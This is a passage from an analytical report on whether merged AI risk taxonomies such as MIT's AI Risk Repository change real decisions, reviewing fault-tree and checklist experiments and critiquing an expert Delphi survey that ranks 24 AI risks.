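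The merged lists did not cover everything the team needed. Twelve of the 50 scenarios came from outside existing taxonomies. Academic lists covered harms to society but often left out problems that worry companies, such as dependence on a supplier or trouble fitting AI into daily operations.

The controls also had a gap, which the team noticed only when it compared them with Colorado's law. They didn't cover one of the 14 requirements, a duty to disclose algorithmic discrimination that a company discovers in its own system. The team's risk list already included fairness and bias, but listing a risk doesn't require anyone to report discrimination they find. The team added a control for responding to incidents, which brought the total to 42.

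Eisenberg et al. checked their risk list mainly by interviewing six colleagues. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how much any control reduces risk, and that no independent party has assessed whether companies using the framework comply with the law.

The product has since grown, and Credo AI now advertises 16 types of risk and 80 scenarios. It tells customers that they no longer need to reconcile lists from MIT, NIST and ISO by hand. It also says that each scenario has at least one control in its library that can mitigate it. That claim describes how the company matched controls to scenarios and doesn't show that the controls work.

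Eisenberg acknowledges MIT's contribution in his testimonial, so both sides confirm the second level. The software might well help a customer find a risk she would have missed or add a safeguard, but there seems to be no public account of this happening.

IBM makes a stronger claim for its own list, the AI Risk Atlas. It says in its software documentation that many of its enterprise customers have used the Atlas to reason about the risks in their AI systems. If so, the Atlas may well have had effects at the third level, but IBM doesn't name the customers or describe anything they found.

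The software takes a description of a planned use and suggests risks and safeguards. Vejsbjerg and colleagues designed it to fit into companies' existing procedures, but that doesn't show that companies use it. It also stores the Repository and AIR 2024, so a company could work with either list without visiting its creators' websites. Raman and colleagues also drew on AIR 2024 for their own taxonomy.

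These cases overlap. Credo AI built its list partly from the Repository and partly from IBM's Atlas, and IBM's software now includes Credo AI's framework. Saeri and colleagues, who compiled MIT's list of mitigations, cite Credo AI's framework as earlier work, and Eisenberg says MIT's mitigation taxonomy shaped how Credo AI organized its controls. Much of the evidence therefore comes from three organizations that borrow from one another. The cases show that people who build such tools find each other's lists useful, but give less evidence that anyone else does.

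### Researchers

Researchers use the Repository mostly as a coding scheme, a fixed set of labels for sorting material. Rao and colleagues applied it to model cards, and *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* applied it to news articles. The MIT team has used the 24 subdomains to code company documents and has based an expert survey on them.

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* confirms another such use. Its editors apply three taxonomies to reports of harm: one from CSET that classifies harms that matter for public policy, one that traces the technical causes of each incident, and one from the MIT Repository. The database's page on the MIT taxonomy explains the labels for who caused a risk and whether they intended it. The editors added this taxonomy without replacing the other two, much as the sceptics would predict.

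The database's editors also work closely with the MIT team. Simon Mylius of the MIT team developed its incident tracker, and some of the tracker's analysis appears on the database's website. Sean McGregor, who launched the database, advises the Initiative.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies and other groups, seems to use the Repository in a similar way. Madhu Srikumar, its head of AI safety governance, writes in a testimonial on MIT's website that the taxonomy lets her organization map real incidents and track patterns. The testimonial appears to be the only public evidence of this use. She adds that the taxonomy helps people in policy have "more grounded discussions" about safeguards, which could matter a good deal but would be hard to verify.

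Sorting incidents is still a second-level use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker lets people view incidents by type of risk and open individual records, so it could reach the third level if a user browsing them found a failure that her own organization had overlooked.

### Has any use changed a decision about a system?

No public case shows that a merged list led anyone to deploy, change or stop an AI system.

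Decisions of this kind sometimes leave a public record. Bengio and colleagues compare the safety frameworks of the largest AI developers. Under the version of Meta's framework they reviewed, the company will not release a model it rates as high-risk and will stop developing one it rates as critical. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. These are fourth-level effects of naming a risk, but the developers named the risks in their own short lists, which typically have two to four headings. No public evidence links these decisions to the Repository or another merged list.

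Most organizations have good reasons to keep such decisions private. Bengio and colleagues note that commercial concerns often make it hard for developers to share their risk assessments. A hospital that decides against a triage tool has no product to announce, and its managers may not want to criticize a vendor in public. Lawyers may discourage a company from recording that it considered a danger and went ahead, because a plaintiff could use the record in court.

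Companies can also reuse the Repository's categories without naming MIT. Suppose a company copies "overreliance and unsafe use" into its purchasing form, and two years later a manager rejects a product because of the vendor's answer in that row. The Repository would have contributed to the decision, but the manager may never have heard of it.

The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that such decisions don't happen. It is some evidence because the MIT team has good reason to publicize a case in which its list stopped a dangerous deployment, and none of the five uses and six testimonials on its page describes one. Perhaps the team doesn't know of a case, or the company involved won't let it publish.

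The Repository is typical in this respect. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in general, partly because organizations report few incidents and outsiders can't see how consistently they follow their own procedures.

Thompson lists what organizations do privately among the gaps his team wants to fill, and proposes to survey them. If the team only asks companies whether they find the Repository useful, it will mostly collect more testimonials. It would learn more by asking, for one recent purchase or release, which risks staff had written down before they opened the list, which they added afterwards, and what they did about the added ones.

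## Do longer risk lists improve judgement?

Researchers have tested whether a list helps people find risks they would otherwise miss, in experiments with students, car mechanics, programmers and project managers. These experiments used fault diagrams and software checklists, not AI risk taxonomies, so their results are only indirect evidence about the Repository.

### What people forget when a list leaves it out

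In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a diagram called a fault tree, which sorted the possible reasons a car won't start into branches. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students got a version with three of the named branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each branch they could see.

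Students with a shorter tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how far they fell short. The third column below shows what they should have put there, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Who saw a shorter tree | People | Should have been "other" | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
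| Students (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 29 | 47% | 14% |
| Students (no battery, fuel system or other engine problems) | 26 | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 16 | 44% | 22% |

The students gave most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches they could see. For example, the first group blamed the battery for 43% of failures, while students who had the full tree blamed it for 26%.

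The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. They did a little better than this suggests, giving "all other problems" about half the weight it should have had, while students gave it about a third. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so the difference could be due to chance.

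This is good evidence for preferring a longer list. A safety officer whose framework covers 8 of the Repository's 24 subdomains is in much the same position as a student who saw only half the tree. She will probably give too little weight to the other 16 subdomains. She may also underestimate the total danger, since people in a second study who saw a shorter tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

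The same result is a reason not to trust the longer list too much, since people will also neglect whatever the 24 subdomains leave out. Adding a row for "other risks" wouldn't solve this, because every tree in the experiment had such a branch and people still underused it.

How a list is divided also affects judgment. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that splitting one branch of a fault tree into two made people think it was more important, while adding detail to the branches had only small effects (*Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, 2012, a reprint of the original study). If this holds for AI risks, the 1,725 entries under the Repository's headings may have little effect on how people weigh risks, but the choice of headings could have more. The Repository divides socioeconomic and environmental harm into six subdomains and misinformation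 into two, so a committee might give the first domain more attention than it would if that domain had fewer subdomains.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the neglect of missing branches:

- Availability: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page is harder to think of.
- Ambiguity: the headings are vague enough that people count some missing causes under the ones they can see.
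- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

They found that availability was the main cause and that ambiguity added to it. Warnings that the list is incomplete, which the Repository already includes, might be enough if misplaced trust were the main problem, but they don't bring missing risks to mind. It would probably help more to have the hospital's staff write down their own worries before they open the list, so that reading it can't keep them from thinking of those worries.

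Everyone in the fault-tree study saw a tree of some kind, so the study didn't test whether people with a list do better than people without one.

### A checklist compared with one instruction

A list could help because of what is on it, or only because it makes people think about a subject they would otherwise have ignored. An experiment in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) helps to separate these explanations. The researchers asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. They had planted two security flaws in the code. It copied sensitive information about users into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

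One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security problems. The other two groups got the same instruction as the second, plus a checklist. One group's checklist was general and had 22 items, while the other's had only 7, all of which applied to this code. Both checklists covered the planted flaws.

| Group | People | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
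| No special instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Same instruction and 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Same instruction and 7 items | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction made a large difference, but the checklists had no statistically detectable effect. More than half of the reviewers given a seven-item list that covered the log flaw still missed it.

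Braz and colleagues write that people who received the instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw. That figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. People without the instruction found 12% of the planted flaws, while those in the three groups that had it found 54%, about four and a half times as many, which is still a very large effect for one instruction.

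The reviewers' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Reviewers who missed the log flaw without the instruction most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. Three people who missed the MD5 flaw said finding it wasn't their job, and one had assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment. The only person without the instruction who noticed the log flaw worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake.

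Other research on instructions had similar results. Braz and colleagues describe a study by Naiakshina and others in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. None of the students given an ordinary task description stored the passwords securely, while 12 of those asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

The result for checklists is less certain. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is more than 20 percentage points either way, so the checklists could have had a useful benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. Everyone who had a checklist also had the instruction, so the experiment didn't test checklists alone. A hospital purchasing committee may never have been told to look for harms from AI, and a list of 24 subdomains might have the same effect on it as the instruction had on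 these programmers.

Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 165 finished it, and the researchers excluded 15 of those. The only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, so the people who completed the code review may be more careful than average, and careful people may need a checklist less.

Braz and colleagues review earlier studies of software checklists, which had mixed results. In one experiment, undergraduates found more problems and raised half as many false alarms when they used a checklist. Three other experiments found no significant difference between people who used a checklist and people who read in their own way. The evidence doesn't show that checklists are useless, but it suggests that anyone who claims a benefit for a list should compare it with a plain instruction, because one sentence might work as well as 24 headings.

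### When listing more risks makes people more confident

Longer lists could also do harm if working through them makes people feel they have the risks under control. In a 2004 experiment that raised this possibility, the psychologists Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz asked some students to think of three ways they might fail an exam and others to think of twelve. The students who came up with twelve were more optimistic about their results.

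Jørgensen (2010), in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, looked for the same effect among software professionals. In each of four experiments, he randomly assigned people to spend either a little or more effort identifying risks. In the first three, developers then estimated how many hours they would need to build a small system and how likely the project was to succeed. In the fourth, project managers estimated the chance that next year's edition of the conference they were attending would succeed.

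| Participants | Average number of risks listed | Median estimate of hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 or 3.0 | 160 or 150 | 80% or 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 or 3.4 | 120 or 80 | 80% or 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 or 4.1 | 316 or 200 | 70% or 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 or 7.9 | not asked | 55% or 70% |

The second figure in each pair is for the group that put in more effort. That group always gave lower estimates of the work and was never less confident. At least in Poland, its lower estimates were also less accurate. Four companies had already built nearly the same system, taking a median of about 700 hours.

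No single experiment is convincing. Estimates varied a great deal from person to person, and chance alone could easily have produced most of the differences. For confidence in success, the four one-sided p-values were 0.10, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra effort had no effect, and a one-sided one counts only differences in the predicted direction.) Jørgensen's case rests on the agreement between the four experiments. Stouffer's method is a simple way to check how much that agreement is worth. It converts each p-value to a z-score, adds the scores and divides by the square root of their number:

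combined z = (1.28 + 0.84 + 1.64 + 0.52) / √4 ≈ 2.1

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, which is reasonably strong evidence. The same calculation for the three sets of hours gives about 0.06. So the effect on confidence is probably real, but the evidence that people also underestimate the work is weaker.

After the exercise, 79% of the Vietnamese developers in the second group rated their own competence for the job as good or very good, compared with 60% in the other group. It is less clear that the number of risks made developers feel better prepared. In Vietnam and Poland, the second group also had to think back over what had gone wrong in similar work, and the Polish developers rated the likelihood and severity of each risk. Any of this could have had the same effect.

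Jørgensen offers several explanations, but his experiments can't distinguish between them. One is the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their control over events. Naming a risk makes it familiar, and a familiar risk can feel manageable even if nobody has done anything about it.

Another is that the last risks people think of tend to be minor. Of the 25 Polish developers in the second group, 15 rated the first risk they wrote down as severe, but only 3 rated their last one as severe. If the most recent risk is freshest in their minds when they make an estimate, they may be less worried at the end of a long list than they were near the top. An experiment on pain found something similar. People held one hand in cold water for a minute, and in another trial did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer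 trial, although it involved more pain in total.

A third explanation is that people who struggle to think of a twelfth way to fail may take the struggle as a sign that failure is unlikely. This wouldn't apply to a printed list, because someone else has already thought of the items, but the other two explanations could. The last of the Repository's 24 subdomains is multi-agent risks, which would seem remote to a hospital buying a single triage tool. A hospital committee that went through the subdomains in order would therefore make its decision just after dismissing a risk.

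But in the fault-tree research, people who saw more branches thought the car was more likely to fail. Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, because it becomes easier to imagine. Their example is recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when scientists raised a hypothetical danger of contamination and frightening scenarios then filled the public debate.

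These findings are compatible if the effect of a longer list depends on whether the extra items are new to people. Jørgensen chose simple projects without hidden difficulties so that more effort would rarely turn up anything important, and his participants mostly added small risks they had thought of themselves. The shorter fault trees, by contrast, left out major causes such as the ignition. A merged list will probably make the committee more cautious if it contains serious risks that the members hadn't considered. If most of the list is irrelevant or already familiar, it may reassure them without good reason.

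Jørgensen suggests estimating the work assuming nothing goes wrong, then adding the expected effect of each identified risk and an allowance for unidentified ones. He doesn't recommend identifying fewer risks. This way, a longer list can only raise the total. The hospital could use the same method to estimate how often the triage tool will rank urgent patients as routine, starting from the vendor's test results and adding an estimate for each risk on its list. The estimates would be rough, but considering more risks could no longer make the tool look safer.

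### Finding risks without changing the decision

People can identify more risks without changing their decisions. *The Impact of Risk Checklists on Project Manager's Risk Perception* (Li, 2013) summarises an earlier study in which checklists helped software project managers identify more risks, but the number they identified didn't significantly correlate with their decisions. Li doesn't name the study, but it is probably *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception* (Keil and colleagues, 2008), which Li co-wrote.

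The checklist had an effect at the third of the five levels, with no sign of one at the fourth. However, a count of risks is a poor measure of whether a list affected a decision. A manager might ignore nine small risks and cancel the project because of the tenth. Li suspected something like this and planned to survey IT project managers to find out which items influenced them most.

Information about the particular case may help more than a general list. *Less is More* tested general and tailored reminders about code, while *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (2024) tested Gherald, a tool for assessing how risky code changes are. Among 48 participants, those who had the tool were more aware of which changes were risky and reviewed code more effectively. They also tended to find known defects faster, but that difference could have been chance. The experiment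 didn't compare the tool with a checklist, so it can't show which is better. It does show that help with assessing risk can improve people's work, so it's less likely that checklists had weak results just because reviewers ignore all advice.

### From software projects to AI risks

The tendency to overlook items missing from a list seems the most likely of these results to carry over to AI. Both students and experienced mechanics showed it, and the main explanation for it isn't specific to cars. People who buy AI systems may be even more prone to it, because they can have less relevant experience than a mechanic who has seen many cars that wouldn't start. A hospital, for example, may be buying its first triage tool.

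The checklist result is harder to transfer. The Repository's 24 subdomains are close in number to the 22 items that Braz and colleagues used, which they had cut from an official list of 78 because earlier research recommended one-page checklists. But a reviewer could verify their items on the screen, and nobody can see "overreliance and unsafe use" by looking at a triage tool. The committee would have to imagine how tired nurses will behave six months after installation. A heading might help with that more than it helps someone spot a line of faulty code, or it might help less, because it doesn't specify where to look.

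What readers already know also matters. Most programmers know something about security, so an instruction reminds them to use that knowledge. It can't remind a purchasing manager of a risk she has never heard of, such as a system performing worse for some groups of patients, but a list could tell her about it. This is the best reason to think that a merged AI risk list might do better than these software checklists did.

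The overconfidence result is the most doubtful of the three. The developers Jørgensen studied usually spent 10 to 20 minutes on the whole task, worked alone, and knew that nobody would build the system. He thinks the effect may shrink when people wait between listing the risks and making the estimate, and may disappear when they go on to plan what to do about each risk. The effect may therefore be a problem for a committee that fills in the form ten minutes before a vote but not for a hospital that takes two months over a purchase.

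### How to test a merged list directly

A direct test would ask people who do this work, such as hospital safety officers and auditors, to make realistic purchasing decisions. Some participants would use the Repository and others would not. Each would receive files on several AI systems, containing what a buyer would have known at the time of purchase. Some of the systems would have later caused serious trouble, for reasons that investigators have established. Others would have worked well, so that participants couldn't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

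The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups and give them all the same amount of time:

1. The files alone.
2. The files and one instruction, to consider how the system could harm patients, staff or the hospital.
3. The files, the instruction and the headings of a single framework that covers about 8 of the 24 subdomains.
4. The files, the instruction and all 24 subdomains.

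Comparing the second group with the fourth would show whether the list has any benefit that an instruction can't provide. Comparing the third with the fourth would test whether merging adds value. If the third group did as well as the fourth, any decent framework would be enough.

Some of the problems in the files should fall outside the 24 subdomains. Dependence on a single supplier would be a good choice, since Credo AI found that academic lists often left it out. If people with the Repository found more listed problems but fewer unlisted ones than people with only the instruction, the list would be narrowing their attention. The researchers could also borrow a question from the fault-tree study and ask what share of the system's future failures will come from causes the participant hasn't written down. People who give a lower figure without having found more of the problems have become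 overconfident.

Participants would then approve the system, reject it, or approve it on conditions they specify. Assessors who don't know which group each participant was in would score the decisions and count false alarms. False alarms matter because a list that leads people to demand twenty irrelevant tests wastes effort, even if it also leads them to demand a useful one.

The experiment would need to be considerably larger than the one on code review. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

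n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who find a given problem and d is the smallest improvement worth detecting. With groups of this size, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of d. If half the people find the problem without the list, detecting an improvement of 15 percentage points takes about 178 people per group, or just over 700 in all. Groups of 40, like those of Braz and colleagues, would reliably detect only improvements of about 32 points or more. Having each person review several systems would reduce the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because someone who reviews one system carefully tends to be careful with all of them.

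Even this experiment would stop at the fourth level, because the systems in the files would never be used on patients. A health authority could go further by adding the 24 subdomains to the purchasing forms of some randomly chosen hospitals and a single instruction to the forms of the other hospitals. After a year, it could compare the two groups by the contracts they signed, the conditions they attached and the number of urgent patients who waited too long.

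## Can a comprehensive list be turned into priorities?

A purchasing form based on the Repository's 24 subdomains has separate rows for environmental harm, AI welfare and unreliable software. If hospital staff have the time and money to deal with only two of these, the form doesn't help them choose. As Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, the Repository doesn't include likelihoods or severities. It also doesn't show how one risk leads to another, such as how rushing a product to market can leave it poorly tested.

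The Repository's team has since asked experts for some of the missing judgments. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 people rate the 24 subdomains using the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the others' answers and reasons, and can change their own ratings. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repetition lets anyone who misread a question correct the mistake. The experts don't have to agree at the end, and any disagreements that remain after they have read each other's reasons probably reflect real differences in judgment.

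### How the experts rated the 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. They rated the severity of only those risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. Two of the ten look like this:

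| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

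| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

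Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%: the three at 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5%.

The last figure includes AI welfare, which Saeri and colleagues left out of their charts. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, and the experts interpreted the question in different ways.

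### What the severity score measures

To get the severity score, the team multiplied each level's number by its probability and added the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

expected severity = (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

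This treats each step on the scale as equally large. But the step from level 1 to level 2 can be a few thousand dollars, while the step from level 4 to level 5 is at least $90 billion. The same example looks very different in dollars, even with the lowest loss in each band:

expected loss = (0.30 × $10,000) + (0.30 × $1 million) + (0.15 × $100 million) + (0.05 × $100 billion) ≈ $5 billion

The 5% chance of catastrophe contributes about a tenth of the severity score but more than 99% of the expected loss. Two risks with the same score can therefore have very different expected losses. A risk certain to cause substantial harm, with fewer than 100 people hurt, scores 3. So does a risk with even odds of negligible or catastrophic harm, which has a 50% chance of killing more than a million people.

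Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000 as advising organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. Their score weights the level numbers by likelihood, which isn't the same thing. For someone who wants to prevent as much harm as possible, the chance of catastrophe is a better guide, and it gives a different order. Competitive dynamics ties for first place on severity but has a lower chance of catastrophe than power centralization. Environmental harm isn't among the top five on severity, yet with mitigation it has as high a chance of catastrophe as any other risk. (Only 34 experts claimed to know about it, the fewest for any risk.)

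The chart doesn't solve this problem. It plots the severity score against the chance of substantial or worse harm, which is 50% in the example, and describes risks that are high on both as needing immediate attention. But the second number adds little, because both come from the same set of probabilities and a risk that is high on one will usually be high on the other.

The catastrophic level also treats very different events as equivalent. Taken literally, its thresholds equate a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues concede that a global authoritarian takeover might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after six people who tried out the survey said it was too low. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

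### Whether the scores separate the risks

The first and fifth risks differ in average severity by 0.05. An expert could produce that difference by moving 5 of the 100 percentage points up one level. Mitigation lowered the severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53, at least seven times as much. The experts evidently think that mitigation would help, but they rated the leading risks almost equally severe.

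The chances of catastrophe separate the risks a little better. Dangerous capabilities is 8.7 percentage points above false information, a difference with a standard error of about 3.4 points based on the published intervals, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But dangerous capabilities is only 3.5 points above power centralization, with a standard error of about 4. Another panel could easily rank the first four differently. A funder could reasonably use these results to sort risks into broad tiers, but not to decide that the first deserves more money than the third.

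Even the tiers depend on where the cutoffs are set. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a reference point for comparison and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They also say the probabilities describe what experts believe and are not calibrated forecasts. Yet they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. The guidelines they cite come from two US agencies that manage dams. Dam engineers can inspect the structure and study past failures, so their estimates have a firmer basis than a panel's judgments about AI in 2030.

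Even a perfect ranking of dangers wouldn't settle where to spend money, because it leaves out how much the money would reduce each risk. Suppose a government can spend $1 million on either of two risks whose catastrophes would be equally bad. The money would cut the chance of the first from 20% to 19%, or the chance of the second from 10% to 5%. Spending it on the second would prevent five times as much expected harm, although the first is more dangerous.

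The two scenarios provide a little of this information. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics were about 10 percentage points lower with mitigation, so efforts to slow a race may be especially worthwhile. But the survey described the mitigations in one sentence, and each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. Larger reductions are also possible for risks that start with a higher probability. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures work, what they cost or what side effects they have.

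*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 measures for effectiveness and technical feasibility. The three rated highest were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these would be effective in each of the four risk areas surveyed. These ratings are also opinions, but they suggest that a regulator could choose some first steps without ranking the risks, since the same steps would help with several of them.

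### Overlapping categories

Two of the five leading risks overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to cause mass harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems able to help cause it, including by developing weapons. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both. Yet they also say they chose the taxonomy partly because its creators meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, which would let experts rate clearly distinct risks.

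Because the risks overlap, their probabilities can't be added together. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 85%. If all 18 percentages describe the same possible event, the chance is 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

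Competitive dynamics raises a different problem, because it causes most of its harm through other risks. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race between companies might lead one of them to release a model with dangerous capabilities, which a criminal then uses in a cyberattack. That one chain of events could raise the ratings of three of the top five risks. A map of which risks cause which would be a better basis for priorities, since a measure early in the chain might prevent everything after it.

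Some headings are also too broad for ranking them to help much. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a government's autonomous weapons program and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot. A government that sees this heading near the top of the list still can't tell which of the two to deal with first. Saeri and colleagues kept the broad headings because the survey was already long.

### Who the experts were

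The team invited 826 people from its own database and through referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other respondents nominated themselves through a public form or heard about the survey through professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks are probably more worried about them than people who ignore the invitation. Of the respondents who gave a location, 79% were from North America or Europe. Only nine worked for companies developing the most advanced AI.

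Many of the paper's 188 authors also served on the panel. The authors include Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the Repository; Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI; and Delaram Golpayegani, who led the work on AI vocabularies. So the survey partly drew on people who already build or use AI risk taxonomies.

Having experts rate only the risks they know is sensible, but it means that a different group judged each risk. Specialists may have chosen their subject because it worries them, and a ranking then partly compares one group's pessimism with another's. One question avoids this. The team showed all the experts all 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most. If everyone had chosen three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. The leading choices were:

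- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Three of these are also among the five most severe. But overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth for severity. Nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose even the most common concern, so the panel did not agree on what should come first.

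Knowing a subject doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a good forecasting record. Saeri and colleagues defend their own results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that standard is generous, since a 10% estimate would meet it even if the true chance were 1%.

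When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on an online forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo raised another objection. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause of harm and not just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks but only become associated with them as people use it for more things. One of the panel's experts also asked whether "harm" meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. The survey didn't ask for that comparison, which matters for harms such as inequality that existed long before AI.

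Slattery tells Burnham that the study identifies what experts think is "worth paying attention to now" and isn't a prediction. That is a fair reply to people who treat the percentages as forecasts, but it doesn't answer Grilo, because a government deciding how much to spend on AI risks needs to know how much AI adds to them.

### A ranking for the world and a ranking for one hospital

The experts in the study also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk. They rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination, and overreliance and unsafe use. None of these is in the top five of the global severity ranking, and overreliance is close to the bottom. A hospital that followed that ranking would address AI races before nurses' overreliance on a triage tool.

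A bank would have the same problem. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, and the experts rated finance as especially vulnerable to fraud, attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems. Again, none of these is in the global top five. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lets readers look up the results by sector, which is more useful to a bank than the global ranking.

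But a sector is still broad. "Health care and social assistance" includes hospitals, nursing homes and childcare, and one hospital might use AI only for scheduling while another uses it to rank emergency patients. Slattery advises leaders to assess AI one business process at a time, so a hospital might assess emergency triage separately from scheduling.

Some of the global risks do affect a hospital. For example, criminals might use AI to attack its computers, whether or not it buys the triage tool. The hospital should deal with that risk in its security plan, but it isn't a reason to choose one tool over another.

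An organization's priorities also depend on what it can change. A hospital can't do much about power centralization, however severe it is, but it can require a second check of every patient with chest pain who is rated low priority. The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable. The survey is less useful for deciding who should do what, because its single rating of responsibility combined who is able to act, who ought to act, and whose actions cause the harm.

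### The short lists that decision-makers wrote

Regulators and developers had chosen priorities before the Delphi study. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. It specifies four systemic risks they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

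NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI covers 12 risks: weapons information, confabulation, violent or hateful content, data privacy, environmental impacts, bias and homogenization, how people interact with AI, information integrity, information security, intellectual property, obscene or abusive content, and problems with other suppliers' components. This list is shorter than the Repository's, but it is alphabetical, so it doesn't set priorities for a company either.

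Developers' own safety frameworks are narrower. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that the frameworks tend to focus on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

The three kinds of short list match the Delphi study's five most severe risks only in part:

| Delphi study | EU code | NIST profile | Typical developer framework |
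|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics | No | No | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
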